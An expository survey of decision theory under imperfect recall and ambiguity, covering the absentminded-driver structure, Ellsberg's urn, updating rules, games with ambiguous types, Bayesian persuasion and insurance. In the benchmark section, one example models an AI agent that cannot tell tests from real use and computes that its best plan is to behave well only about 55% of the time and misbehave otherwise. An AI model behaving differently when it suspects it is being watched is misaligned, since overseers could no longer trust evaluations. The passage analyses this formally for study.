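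One of their proofs uses a standard puzzle in logic. A formula consists of many clauses, each of which names three variables and holds if at least one of them has the required value, true or false. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause hold. In the corresponding decision problem, nature picks a clause at random and asks the player for the values of its three variables, one at a time. The player sees only the current variable's name and forgets the earlier questions. The payoff is 1 if the answers make the clause hold and 0 otherwise, so a plan with an expected payoff of 1 exists exactly when some assignment makes every clause hold. The player never meets the same question twice in one play, so ordinary forgetting is enough to make the problem hard.

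Stable plans can be easier to find than the best plan. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), an algorithm can find an approximately stable plan under the visit-counting, causal pairing in polynomial time if the required precision is moderate. If the required precision is extremely high, the problem is as hard as other standard problems of finding a point where a continuous search stops improving. Evidentially stable plans can be harder to find. When there is only one signal, such a plan is also the best plan, so finding one is as hard as finding the best plan. With several players, even deciding whether a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists is believed to be harder than the problems in NP.

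#### Sixty-one problems

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares algorithms on 61 problems of three types. The first type consists of random decision trees. In the second, a player searches a network for hidden groups of people and must forget any selected person who turns out not to belong to one, as a privacy rule might require. The third models tests of an AI agent in simulations that it cannot distinguish from real use.

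One of the simplest tests has the same structure as the driver problem. An agent earns 10 for misbehaving in real use and 1 for behaving well. Before that, a tester simulates the agent up to twice, each time with probability 4/5, and the agent earns 0 if it misbehaves in a simulation. If it behaves well with probability g, its ex-ante utility is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g).

The first factor is the probability of reaching real use. The agent's best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which gives a payoff of about 2.43. Always misbehaving gives a payoff of 2, and it is also stable. If the agent behaved well on one occasion, its payoff would fall to 1.8 because it would probably fail the next simulation.

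The comparison includes Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for the best plan and proves that it has found it. The other algorithms look only for stable plans. Projected gradient descent repeatedly moves the probabilities in the direction that raises utility fastest, and AMSGrad is a version that adapts its step size. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture, and then chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. A variant, regret matching⁺, resets negative totals to zero after every step. These methods were already successful in two-player zero-sum games such as poker.

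| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| projected gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| regret matching⁺ | 90% | 70% |

Most runs had a limit of four hours. Gurobi did not finish on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 decision points and outcomes, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. AMSGrad converged most often, but Tewolde, Zhang and their co-authors reported the best of 27 settings for each problem, whereas regret matching has no settings to tune.

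In the detailed results, the methods that look for stable plans found the best plan in every problem that Gurobi solved completely, though most of those problems were small. On a random tree with about 24,000 nodes, Gurobi found a plan worth 0.72 before it ran out of time, while the other methods all converged to plans worth between 0.66 and 0.68.

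## A bet on an urn of unknown composition

The absentminded driver's ex-ante and interim valuations disagreed because the driver could receive the same signal twice. The two valuations can also disagree for a player who forgets nothing and never receives the same signal twice, if that player has no single probability distribution to update. Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity.

The standard example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The player chooses between two bets on the color of one drawn ball. The first wins if the ball is black or yellow, and the second wins if it is red or yellow. A winning bet pays 1 and a losing bet pays 0. The first bet wins on exactly 60 balls, while the second wins on at least 30 and at most 90. The people Ellsberg asked typically preferred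 the first bet, which has a known chance of winning.

Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin model of 1989 describes this preference. The player considers a set of probability distributions, or priors, and values each strategy at its lowest expected utility under any of them. Here each possible number of black balls, from 0 to 60, gives one prior. "Black or yellow" is worth ⅔ under all of them. "Red or yellow" is worth only ⅓ if there are 60 black balls, so the player values it at ⅓.

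Now suppose the player learns whether the ball is yellow before choosing a bet, and updates each prior by Bayes' rule. If the urn has b black balls, a ball that is not yellow is black with probability b/(30 + b) and red with probability 30/(30 + b). After the signal "not yellow", "black or yellow" wins only if the ball is black, which has probability 0 in the worst case (b = 0). "Red or yellow" wins only if the ball is red, which has probability 1/3 in the worst case (b = 60).

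| Bet | Before the signal | After "not yellow" | After "yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| black or yellow | ⅔ | 0 | 1 |
| red or yellow | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |

The ranking reverses after "not yellow", and the bets tie after "yellow". Under expected utility, the ex-ante value of a bet is a weighted average of its interim values. "Red or yellow" is worth at least as much as "black or yellow" after either signal, so its average would be at least as high whatever weights the player gave the signals. The table ranks it lower ex ante, so the ex-ante values in the table can't be such averages.

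This happens because the worst-case prior changes with the signal. Before the signal, an urn without black balls is no worse for the bet on "black or yellow" than any other, since its 60 yellow balls make up for the missing black ones. Once the player learns that the ball is not yellow, the yellow balls no longer help, and the bet loses if the urn has no black balls.

A player who does not foresee the reversal can lose money. Suppose payoffs are in money and the player holds a ticket for "red or yellow". Before the signal, the player would pay 0.2 to exchange it for "black or yellow", which seems worth ⅓ more. After "not yellow", the player would pay another 0.2 to change back, and would then be 0.4 poorer with the original ticket. After "yellow", both tickets pay 1, so the player has lost the 0.2 paid for the first exchange.

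### Consistency or consequentialism

The reversal violates dynamic consistency. In Ellsberg's urn, a maxmin player cannot satisfy both dynamic consistency and consequentialism, which requires the choice after a signal to depend only on what can still happen.

Of two further bets, one pays only on red and the other only on black. Before the signal they are worth ⅓ and 0, so the player prefers red. But the player also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". After the signal "not yellow", yellow is no longer possible, so choosing between red and black is the same as choosing between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Consequentialism therefore requires the same choice in both cases, whereas dynamic consistency requires the player to choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second.

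A player who maximises expected utility avoids the conflict because a prize on yellow adds the same amount to both bets. Leonard Savage generalised this into the sure-thing principle, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on what they pay in cases where they pay the same. Siniscalchi notes that, under some auxiliary assumptions, this principle is equivalent to dynamic consistency and Bayesian updating together. Players who violate it are therefore normally dynamically inconsistent.

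A player can also violate the principle without ambiguity. In an example based on one of Siniscalchi's, someone draws one of 100 balls numbered 1 to 100. Numbers 12 to 100 pay $1 million. If the number is 11 or lower, the player learns only that, and chooses between a sure $1 million and a gamble that pays nothing on ball 1 and $5 million on balls 2 to 11. The utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2. The player knows every probability but weights each increase in utility by the square of the probability of getting at least that much.

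Before the draw, the sure option guarantees $1 million and is worth 1. The gamble gives at least $1 million with probability 0.99 and $5 million with probability 0.1, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, and the player plans to take the sure million. After learning that the number is 11 or below, the player values the gamble at 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, and takes it.

### A larger set of priors

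Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism by requiring the set of priors to be rectangular. This means that combining the signal probabilities from one prior with the updated probabilities after each signal from others always gives another prior in the set. The player's value today is then the worst-case average of tomorrow's worst-case values, so backward calculation works again.

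The priors for Ellsberg's urn are not rectangular. The probability of "not yellow" ranges from ⅓ to 1, and so does the probability of red after that signal. The two probabilities are linked because both depend on the number of black balls, but a rectangular set has to allow every combination. Setting both to 1 gives a prior under which the ball is certainly red, and setting both to ⅓ gives red a probability of 1/9.

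With the enlarged set, "black or yellow" is worth 0 before the signal, because one prior in the set makes red certain. "Red or yellow" is still worth ⅓. The player now prefers "red or yellow" both before the signal and after "not yellow". This removes the inconsistency, but the player no longer makes the choice that Ellsberg's urn was meant to explain. The enlarged set also contains priors that contradict the one known fact about the urn, that a third of the balls are red.

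Whether a set of priors is rectangular depends on which signals the player will receive. Suppose the player learns whether the ball is red. Every prior gives red a probability of ⅓, and after "not red" the probability of black can be anything from 0 to 1. The original set contains all these combinations, so it is already rectangular for this signal. "Black or yellow" is worth 0 after "red" and 1 after "not red", which average to ⅔. "Red or yellow" is worth 1 after "red" and 0 after "not red", which average to ⅓. The player can therefore make Ellsberg's choice and remain consistent.

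Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, extend the condition beyond maxmin to people who choose plans for consumption over time. They compare two ways to value a plan: evaluating the whole stream at once, and working backward one period at a time. Dynamic consistency requires the two values to be equal, a condition they call generalized rectangularity. If it holds, and people also prefer a plan that is better in every state, then adding a fixed amount of utility to every outcome must leave their attitude to ambiguity unchanged, which an experimenter can test directly.

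### Updating that depends on the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism. In their model, the player applies Bayes' rule to only some of the priors, and which priors they update depends on the choice they faced and the plan they made.

For example, a player who planned to bet on "black or yellow" might keep only the priors with at least 30 black balls. After "not yellow", that bet is worth 30/60 = ½ and "red or yellow" is worth 30/90 = ⅓, so the player keeps to the plan. If the choice were between red alone and black alone, the player would plan to bet on red and could keep all the priors, since red would remain the better bet. The news and the remaining payoffs are the same in the two situations, but the updated beliefs differ.

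Whether this is reasonable depends on whether a prize that the player can no longer win should still affect the choice. Mark Machina argued in 1989 that a person without expected-utility preferences has no reason to ignore it. If the prize does affect the choice, the player must remember the prize on yellow after learning that the ball is not yellow, and an observer who sees only the remaining options cannot predict the choice.

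The same approach works for models that do not focus on the worst case. Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, use the smooth ambiguity model, in which a player gives each prior π a weight μ(π) and values a strategy at

Σ μ(π) · φ(U(π)).

U(π) is the strategy's expected utility under π, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is concave, the player dislikes strategies whose expected utility varies a lot between priors. If φ is linear, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

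Suppose the urn holds either 60 black balls or 60 yellow ones in addition to the red, each with weight ½, and φ(x) = ln(1 + x). "Black or yellow" wins with probability ⅔ in either case. "Red or yellow" wins with probability ⅓ if the 60 balls are black and 1 if they are yellow. The player considers this as good as a known chance of 0.63 and therefore prefers "black or yellow".

After "not yellow", Bayes' rule raises the weight on the black urn to ¾, because that urn never produces a yellow ball. "Black or yellow" is then as good as a known chance of 0.47 and "red or yellow" as good as 0.48, so the ranking reverses again. Hanany and Klibanoff's smooth rule prevents the reversal by multiplying each urn's Bayesian weight by the slope of φ at the plan's value before the signal, divided by the slope at its value afterwards. In the black urn, the plan to bet on "black or yellow" has value ⅔ both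 before and after the signal, so the weight does not change. In the yellow urn, its value falls from ⅔ to 0, so the weight is multiplied by 0.6.

| Updating after "not yellow" | Weight on the black urn | "Black or yellow" | "Red or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 3/4 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| smooth rule | 5/6 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, Hanany and Klibanoff develop consistent updating rules for several other models, including one in which players minimise their greatest possible regret. In *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) identify a condition, similar to rectangularity, under which a smooth-model player can satisfy both principles at once.

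### Foreseeing the switch

Siniscalchi keeps consequentialism, accepts that preferences may reverse, and treats the player as a consistent planner, like the person who expected to put off a task.

Suppose that before the signal the player can either wait or take a safe option that pays ½ on red or black and 1 on yellow. Waiting pays 1 if the ball is yellow and otherwise lets the player bet on red or black. The best plan is to wait and then bet on black, which amounts to a bet on "black or yellow" and is worth ⅔. But the player knows that after "not yellow" they would bet on red, which makes waiting worth only ⅓. The safe option is worth ½ in the worst case, when there are no yellow balls, so the player takes it.

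If waiting and the safe option paid nothing on yellow, the player would wait. Betting on red would then be the best plan from the start, worth ⅓ compared with ⅙ for the safe option. The prize on yellow therefore affects whether the player waits, but not which bet they choose after learning "not yellow".

A consistent planner may also refuse free information. Choosing a bet now is worth ⅔, while choosing after hearing whether the ball is yellow is worth ⅓, so the player would give up as much as ⅓ to choose before the signal. Critics of ambiguity models often cite such refusals as a paradox. Siniscalchi replies that the player is refusing the later choice that comes with the information, just as someone might pay to be held to a plan.

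### Which signals does the player expect?

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that economists have misstated dynamic consistency. The principle concerns how a person plans to act on what they might learn, so it should apply to the signals that the person expects, but the usual argument applies it to signals that the theorist has chosen.

Hill's example replaces the player with an investor. A drug company is testing a product whose performance will be regular with probability ⅓, while the probabilities of good and bad performance are unknown. The investor can hold an asset that pays if performance is good or bad, or one that pays if it is regular or bad. This is Ellsberg's urn, with regular performance corresponding to red, good to black and bad to yellow.

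The standard argument assumes that the investor expects to learn only whether performance is bad. But the company might instead report whether performance is good, publish the full results, or announce nothing. Suppose the investor thinks the company will either announce whether performance is bad or stay silent. The investor's present choice then corresponds to two later ones, after "not bad" and after silence. If the investor prefers regular to good after "not bad" but still prefers "good or bad" after silence, the present preference agrees with one of the later ones. Hill holds that dynamic consistency requires no more than this.

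Hill proves that if the investor expects exactly the theorist's signals, dynamic consistency requires the priors to be rectangular. Such an investor does not make Ellsberg's choices, so the argument does not apply to them. An investor who makes those choices must expect different signals. Hill also concludes that someone under ambiguity turns down information only when it replaces other information they expected to receive.

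This defence implies that "black or yellow" should fall in value from ⅔ to 0 if we credibly tell the player that they will hear only whether the ball is yellow. The bet still pays the same on every colour, and its value should fall even if the player has to commit before the signal and so cannot use the news. Anybody who justifies rectangular priors by the signals the player will receive has to accept this consequence.

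### When the signal is a player's own type

In Harsanyi's games, ambiguity about other players' types can produce the same reversal. Suppose player 1's type is equally likely to be high or low. Player 2's type is high with an unknown probability q between 0.4 and 0.6, independently of player 1's type. A contract pays player 1 one unit if the types match.

Before learning their own type, player 1 expects the contract to pay ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½, whatever q is. A high type expects q and a low type expects 1 − q, each of which is 0.4 in the worst case. A maxmin player 1 would therefore prefer the contract to a sure 0.45 before learning their type, but would prefer the sure 0.45 after learning either type.

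Under four assumptions, Ellis (2018) proves in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games* that several players with common preferences can avoid this only by giving up ambiguity about types.

- Each player satisfies consequentialism.
- Each player is dynamically consistent about learning their own type.
- Before learning their types, all players evaluate uncertain payoffs in the same way, apart from their tastes for the outcomes. This generalises the common prior.
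- Every combination of types matters to every player, so nobody treats one as impossible.

Under these assumptions, each player values any strategy that depends only on the players' types as a sum with one term for each combination of types. A payoff that two strategies share therefore cancels when the player compares them, as it does under expected utility, so a player cannot make Ellsberg's choices about types. With maxmin players, all the priors must agree on the probability of each combination of types. Ambiguity can remain only about nature's state, which is not part of any player's type.

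The proof treats the types as a grid, with player 1's types as rows and player 2's as columns. Consistency and consequentialism for player 1 mean that preferences between payoffs within one row do not depend on payoffs in the other rows. For player 2, the same is true of columns. Because the players share ex-ante preferences, those preferences have both properties. Each row overlaps with each column, and a theorem that W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 shows that if this independence holds for two overlapping sets, it also holds for their union. Applying the theorem repeatedly eventually separates every cell from the others.

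The last assumption excludes special cases, such as two players who always have the same type. These players can share an ambiguous belief about that type and still satisfy the other three assumptions. But each knows the other's type as soon as they learn their own, and no strategic uncertainty remains.

Ellis shows by example that players can satisfy any two of consequentialism, consistency and common ex-ante behaviour. Nearly all models of auctions and contracts among several ambiguity-averse players violate at least one of the three. A player may accept a contract before learning their type and want to renegotiate it afterwards, even though the contract covers every contingency.

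#### Giving up consequentialism

Hanany and colleagues give up consequentialism. Their requirement, sequential optimality, combines ex-ante optimality with sequential rationality for players with smooth ambiguity preferences. It does not specify how players update, but they prove that sequentially optimal strategies can always be analysed as if every player updated by the smooth rule. With a slightly stronger version of the rule, it is enough to check one-shot deviations.

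Sequential optimality leaves a player's beliefs almost unrestricted immediately after an unexpected move. The paper therefore also defines sequential equilibrium with ambiguity, which adds a version of Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition. Such an equilibrium exists in every finite game of the kind the paper studies, and it coincides with ordinary sequential equilibrium when players are neutral to ambiguity.

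They apply it to an entrant who does not know an incumbent's costs. The incumbent may set a low price to suggest that its costs are low, which economists call limit pricing. Whether this deters entry depends on the entrant's beliefs. They give conditions under which greater aversion to ambiguity makes the range of beliefs that support limit pricing as large as one likes.

#### Giving each player a different set of priors

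*Dynamic Consistency in Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors* (Pahlke, 2018) keeps maxmin, Bayes' rule and dynamic consistency, but drops the common set of priors. All players start from the same imprecise information. Each player then enlarges it into a set of priors that is rectangular for the signals that player will receive. Because players receive different signals, their sets differ and Ellis's theorem does not apply.

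Pahlke's main example adapts a game by Gaurab Aryal and Ronald Stauber, in which nature chooses L, R or O. The player knows that R has probability at least 1 − ε, and the remaining ε could be divided in any way among the three. If nature chooses O, the player gets −1. Otherwise the player learns only that nature did not choose O, and then picks M or N.

| Player's choice | Nature chose L | Nature chose R |
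|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 101 |
| N | 101 | 100 |

Let ε be 0.1. Before the signal, the worst prior puts all of the 0.1 on O, where the player's choice makes no difference. M is then worth 0.9 × 101 − 0.1 = 90.8 and N is worth 89.9, so the player plans to choose M. After the player learns that nature did not choose O, the worst prior for M puts the 0.1 on L instead. M is now worth 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, while N is worth 100. The player then does best by choosing M with probability 1/102 and N otherwise, which makes the expected payoff the same under L and R.

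To restore consistency, Pahlke adds a prior in which both worst cases occur one after the other. O has probability 0.1, and L has a tenth of the remaining 0.9. The ex-ante value of M then falls to 0.81 × 101 − 0.1 ≈ 81.7, and the player plans the mixture that is best after the signal. Pahlke proves that a sequential equilibrium with such beliefs exists in every finite game of this kind.

In a game, another player's action can be the signal, so a player's set of priors may depend on the strategies the others follow. The set then no longer describes what the player knows about nature. Pahlke considers the objection that one could get the same behaviour by giving each player a single prior, the worst one in the enlarged set. Pahlke replies that this would leave the choice of that prior unexplained, whereas the enlarged set comes from the common information and the structure of the game.

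#### Ambiguity that keeps the peace

Ambiguity can also matter when nobody learns anything and no reversal is possible. Pahlke adapts a game from Joseph Greenberg, as do Hanany and colleagues. Two small countries negotiate peace, and a large one will punish one of them if the talks fail. In Pahlke's version, each small country gets 4 if they make peace. A country that breaks off the talks gets 0 if it is punished and 9 if the other is.

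Let μ be the probability that the large country would punish country A. If B intends to make peace, A prefers peace only if 9(1 − μ) is at most 4, so μ must be at least 5/9. Likewise, B prefers peace only if μ is at most 4/9, so no single probability satisfies both. But if both countries think μ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, each fears that it will be the more likely target. Breaking off the talks is then worth 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 to either country, less than the 4 from peace, so both choose peace. The large country therefore has a reason to keep its intentions unclear.

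The countries could also reach peace without ambiguity if A were certain that μ is 0.6 and B were certain that it is 0.4. Hanany and colleagues prove more generally that ambiguity aversion enlarges the set of possible equilibria when all players share the same beliefs, but does not change the set when each player may hold any beliefs.

### Risk measures as worst cases

Even when everyone knows the probabilities in a game, a player may evaluate a plan by its worst case. Banks and engineers often use coherent risk measures, which satisfy four conditions. A plan with lower losses in every case is less risky, mixing two plans does not raise risk above the average of their risks, a fixed extra loss raises risk by that amount, and doubling every loss doubles the risk. Any such measure equals the highest expected loss over a set of reweighted probabilities. It therefore has the same form as maxmin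 utility, with the reweighted probabilities as the priors.

Liu gives an example with average value at risk, here the average loss over the worst outcomes that make up two thirds of the probability. Two players each have type G or H, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each type chooses S or D. Against one strategy of player 2, player 1's best plan before learning their type is to choose D as type G and S as type H, with a risk of 47. Choosing S as type G and D as type H has a risk of 49.

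| Player 1's type and choice | Loss against player 2's types G and H | Average over worst ⅔ | Revised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, D | 59 or 11 | 47 | 39.8 |
| G, S | 52 or 28 | 46 | 42.4 |
| H, S | 59 or 7 | 46 | 59 |
| H, D | 60 or 0 | 45 | 60 |

If each type averages over its own worst two thirds, both types want to abandon the plan. If both did, player 1 would instead be following the plan whose risk is 49.

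Liu's risk-revising players change their attitude to risk when they learn their type, so that each type considers the same outcomes that counted ex ante. Under the plan, the worst two thirds of the probability consists of both losses of 59, with total probability ½, and ⅙ from the loss of 11. This range contains five sixths of type G's probability and half of type H's, so type G averages over its worst five sixths and type H over its worst half. Each type then prefers to follow the plan, as the last column of the table shows. The revised risks average to the ex-ante figure if we use the reweighted probabilities of the types instead of ½ each: ⅝ × 39.8 + ⅜ × 59 = 47.

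Liu proves that if strategies form an equilibrium among players whose revisions are based on those same strategies, they are also an equilibrium ex ante. The converse holds only under an extra condition, roughly that a player who ranks plan A above plan B under the revision based on B also does so under the revision based on A. Without special constructions like these revisions, the only risk measures consistent over time are the expected loss and the largest possible loss.

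These revisions violate consequentialism in the same way as Hanany and Klibanoff's updating, because type G's caution depends on the losses that type H would have suffered. They also depend on which plan the player starts from. In Liu's example, revising from a different pair of strategies makes type G choose S and type H choose D, and the original plan is no longer an equilibrium.

### What people do after the signal

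Experiments can show which principle people give up. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports a version of Ellsberg's problem run with 157 participants in Rotterdam. The bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The even cards had the same composition. A winning colour paid €10.

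Participants first named a colour to bet on if the card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even guaranteed 67 winning cards, because any shortage of blue cards among the odd numbers meant an equal surplus of yellow ones among the even. Choosing red for both gave 66. The experimenters then revealed whether the drawn card was odd or even, and participants chose a colour again. This news removed the guarantee, as learning "not yellow" does in Ellsberg's urn. An ambiguity-averse person who had hedged should now switch to red if they follow consequentialism, and keep their original colour if they are dynamically consistent.

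Based on separate questions about a second bag without numbers, 51 participants were classified as ambiguity-averse and 66 as neutral. Of the averse participants, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Among neutral participants, 21% violated each. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 averse participants who had chosen the hedge, of whom 17 switched to red after the signal and four kept their colour.

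Of all participants, 66% satisfied dynamic consistency and 73% satisfied consequentialism. The figure for consistency is misleading, because 43 people chose red for both odd and even and could stay with red without giving up a hedge. Red for both has one fewer winning card than the hedge, a difference of five cents, and Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that many of the 43 chose it as a shortcut for avoiding ambiguity. If these choices do not count as evidence of consistency, the figure falls to 39% overall and to 18% among the ambiguity-averse.

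Adam Dominiak, Peter Dürsch and Jean-Philippe Lefort ran a dynamic version of Ellsberg's urn experiment in 2012. They asked participants to imagine receiving information instead of giving them any, and used unpaid statements about how strongly participants preferred one bet to separate the ambiguity-averse from the ambiguity-neutral. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, 73% of participants satisfied consequentialism and 32% satisfied dynamic consistency, which fell to 14.5% among the ambiguity-averse. Ellis adds that two experiments from 1997 and 2000 also supported updating rules that violate dynamic consistency.

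Bleichrodt and colleagues test consequentialism by comparing the choice after the signal with the choice from the second bag, which a different person had filled. Anyone who thought the two bags differed could therefore appear to violate consequentialism. Participants also did not know that a signal was coming, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have foreseen their own switch, as a consistent planner does. On Hill's account, it does not test dynamic consistency at all, because dynamic consistency applies only to signals that a person expects.

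## A prosecutor who commits to an investigation before knowing its result

A player who forgets nothing, maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule may still want to abandon the best plan after seeing a signal if other players respond to the plan itself. Such a player gains from commitment, which is binding oneself to a strategy before play.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. A judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least ½. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before learning anything more, the prosecutor chooses an investigation, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor chose,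 and the law requires the prosecutor to report its full outcome.

If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.3 and the judge always acquits. If it always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people then get a "guilty" result, and the other 40 get "innocent". After a "guilty" result the judge's belief is 30/60 = ½, just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty.

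No investigation can produce more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and only 30 of the 100 defendants are. The judge gains nothing from the evidence, since 70 of the 100 verdicts are correct, the same number as if the judge acquitted everybody.

### When the prosecutor writes the report

In this version the prosecutor makes one decision and has nothing to reconsider. Suppose instead that the prosecutor promises to follow the same rule, then learns whether the defendant is guilty and writes the report. The rule leads to a conviction with certainty if the defendant is guilty and with probability 3/7 if not, so its ex-ante value to the prosecutor is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

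A prosecutor who has learned that the defendant is innocent would rather report "guilty". But then every defendant gets the same report, so a judge who expects this learns nothing from it and acquits everyone.

| | Prosecutor keeps to the rule | Always "guilty", judge still convicts | Always "guilty", judge responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the defendant is guilty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value if the defendant is innocent | 3/7 | 1 | 0 |
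| Ex-ante value | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

The proof that the ex-ante and interim valuations agree holds the other players' strategies fixed. The middle column also holds them fixed, and both valuations favour breaking the rule for innocent defendants, which gains 4/7 after that signal and 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4 ex ante. In the last column, the judge responds to the whole rule. By changing the report for innocent defendants, the prosecutor also loses the conviction of every guilty one, and ex-ante utility changes by 0.7 × (−3/7) + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.6.

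Let r be the reporting rule and v the judge's verdicts after each report. In a Nash equilibrium, r maximises U(r, v) with v held fixed. A prosecutor who can commit maximises U(r, v(r)), where v(r) is the judge's best reply to r. The rule with 3/7 is optimal under commitment but does not satisfy the Nash condition.

When the prosecutor can't commit, the judge never convicts in a Nash equilibrium. If one report led to conviction more often than the others, the prosecutor would use it for every defendant, so the judge would learn nothing from it and acquit. If every report led to conviction with the same positive probability, the judge would have to believe after each one that the probability of guilt is at least ½, but these beliefs must average 0.3.

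Kamenica and Gentzkow's own game is consistent with the earlier theorem. The judge sees the investigation, so the judge's strategy specifies a verdict for every investigation and every result. A different investigation can therefore lead to a different verdict even when that strategy is held fixed. An incumbent firm that could visibly commit to fighting entry would gain for the same reason. But the incumbent would never have to fight, whereas the prosecutor has to report "innocent" in 40 cases out of 100.

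Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that their commitment assumption is weaker than it looks. The prosecutor would never want to extend the investigation after seeing the result, because "guilty" already brings a conviction and "innocent" leaves no doubt that the defendant is innocent. The prosecutor could even be free to hide results, as long as they are verifiable and the judge knows which investigation took place, because the judge would treat silence as an "innocent" result. Outside institutions can also enforce commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone.

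Governments face the same problem. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, consider a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build but would pay for dams if houses were already there. If people believed that the government would never build dams, they would stay away. But they expect it to do what is best once the houses exist, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. The government's objective does not change, unlike the tastes of the person who keeps postponing a task. Choosing the best action at each date fails because it ignores how the expected policy affects what people do beforehand.

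### Insurance before and after learning one's risk

Suppose each person has 100 and may lose all of it. The probability of loss is 0.1 for low-risk people and 0.5 for high-risk people, so their expected losses are 10 and 50. The two types are equally common, and nobody yet knows their own type. Utility is the square root of the money a person ends up with. An insurer that covers everyone breaks even at a premium of 30.

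| Arrangement | Low risk | High risk | Before learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| no insurance | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| everyone pays 30 | 8.37 | 8.37 | 8.37 |
| low-risk people pay 10, high-risk people pay 50 | 9.49 | 7.07 | 8.28 |
| only high-risk people buy, at 50 | 9 | 7.07 | 8.04 |

Before learning their risk, everybody would sign the contract at a premium of 30. Afterwards, low-risk people would refuse it, because their expected utility is 9 without insurance and 8.37 with it. The insurer would then have only high-risk customers, lose 20 on each of them and have to raise the premium to 50.

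The premium depends on the buyers' strategy, as the judge's verdict depends on the reporting rule. If the premium stayed at 30 whatever people did, the two valuations would agree. The plan "buy only if my risk turns out to be high" would then be worth (9 + 8.37)/2 = 8.68 ex ante, more than always buying. But no insurer can offer 30 to people who follow that plan.

A participation constraint requires that people do at least as well by joining an arrangement as by staying out. The contract at 30 satisfies this constraint ex ante but violates it at the interim stage for low-risk people.

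Holmstrom and Myerson apply the same distinction to efficiency. An arrangement is ex-ante efficient if no other feasible arrangement gives everybody at least as much expected utility before they learn their types, and gives somebody more. It is interim efficient if no other feasible arrangement gives every type of every person at least as much expected utility, and gives some type more. Suppose for now that the insurer can observe each person's risk and must break even.

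- Charging everyone 30 is efficient in both senses.
- Charging 10 and 50 is interim efficient, because any improvement for low-risk people would have to come from high-risk people's money. It is not ex-ante efficient, since everybody would have preferred 30 before learning their risk.
- Leaving everyone uninsured is neither, because both types prefer the premiums of 10 and 50.

Ex-ante efficiency always implies interim efficiency. An arrangement that helps one type and hurts none would also raise somebody's ex-ante average.

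If the insurer can't observe risk, high-risk people will claim to be low-risk and pay 10. Feasible arrangements must then give people no reason to misreport. Everyone may still reject an efficient arrangement after learning their type, as in the example by Holmstrom and Myerson. They call arrangements that can resist such rejection durable, and prove that efficient durable ones exist.

#### The price of letting people refuse

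*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson's Nobel lecture (2007), uses a bargaining example to show how much can be lost by requiring interim participation. A seller values an object at 0 or 80, and a buyer values it at 100 or 20. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own. Trade can benefit both sides unless the seller's value is 80 and the buyer's is 20. A mediator asks each trader for their value and then recommends a price or no trade.

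If the mediator always splits the difference, a seller with value 0 will lie, because claiming a value of 80 yields an expected profit of 45 and honesty yields 30. A seller with value 0 or a buyer with value 100 is eager to trade. Among plans that treat both sides alike, Myerson's best one sets a price of 50 when both traders are eager. When only one is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the reluctant trader no profit. If they always traded in that case, eager traders would pretend to be reluctant. An eager trader's expected profit is 33.33 and a reluctant trader's is 0, so each trader's ex-ante expected profit is 16.67.

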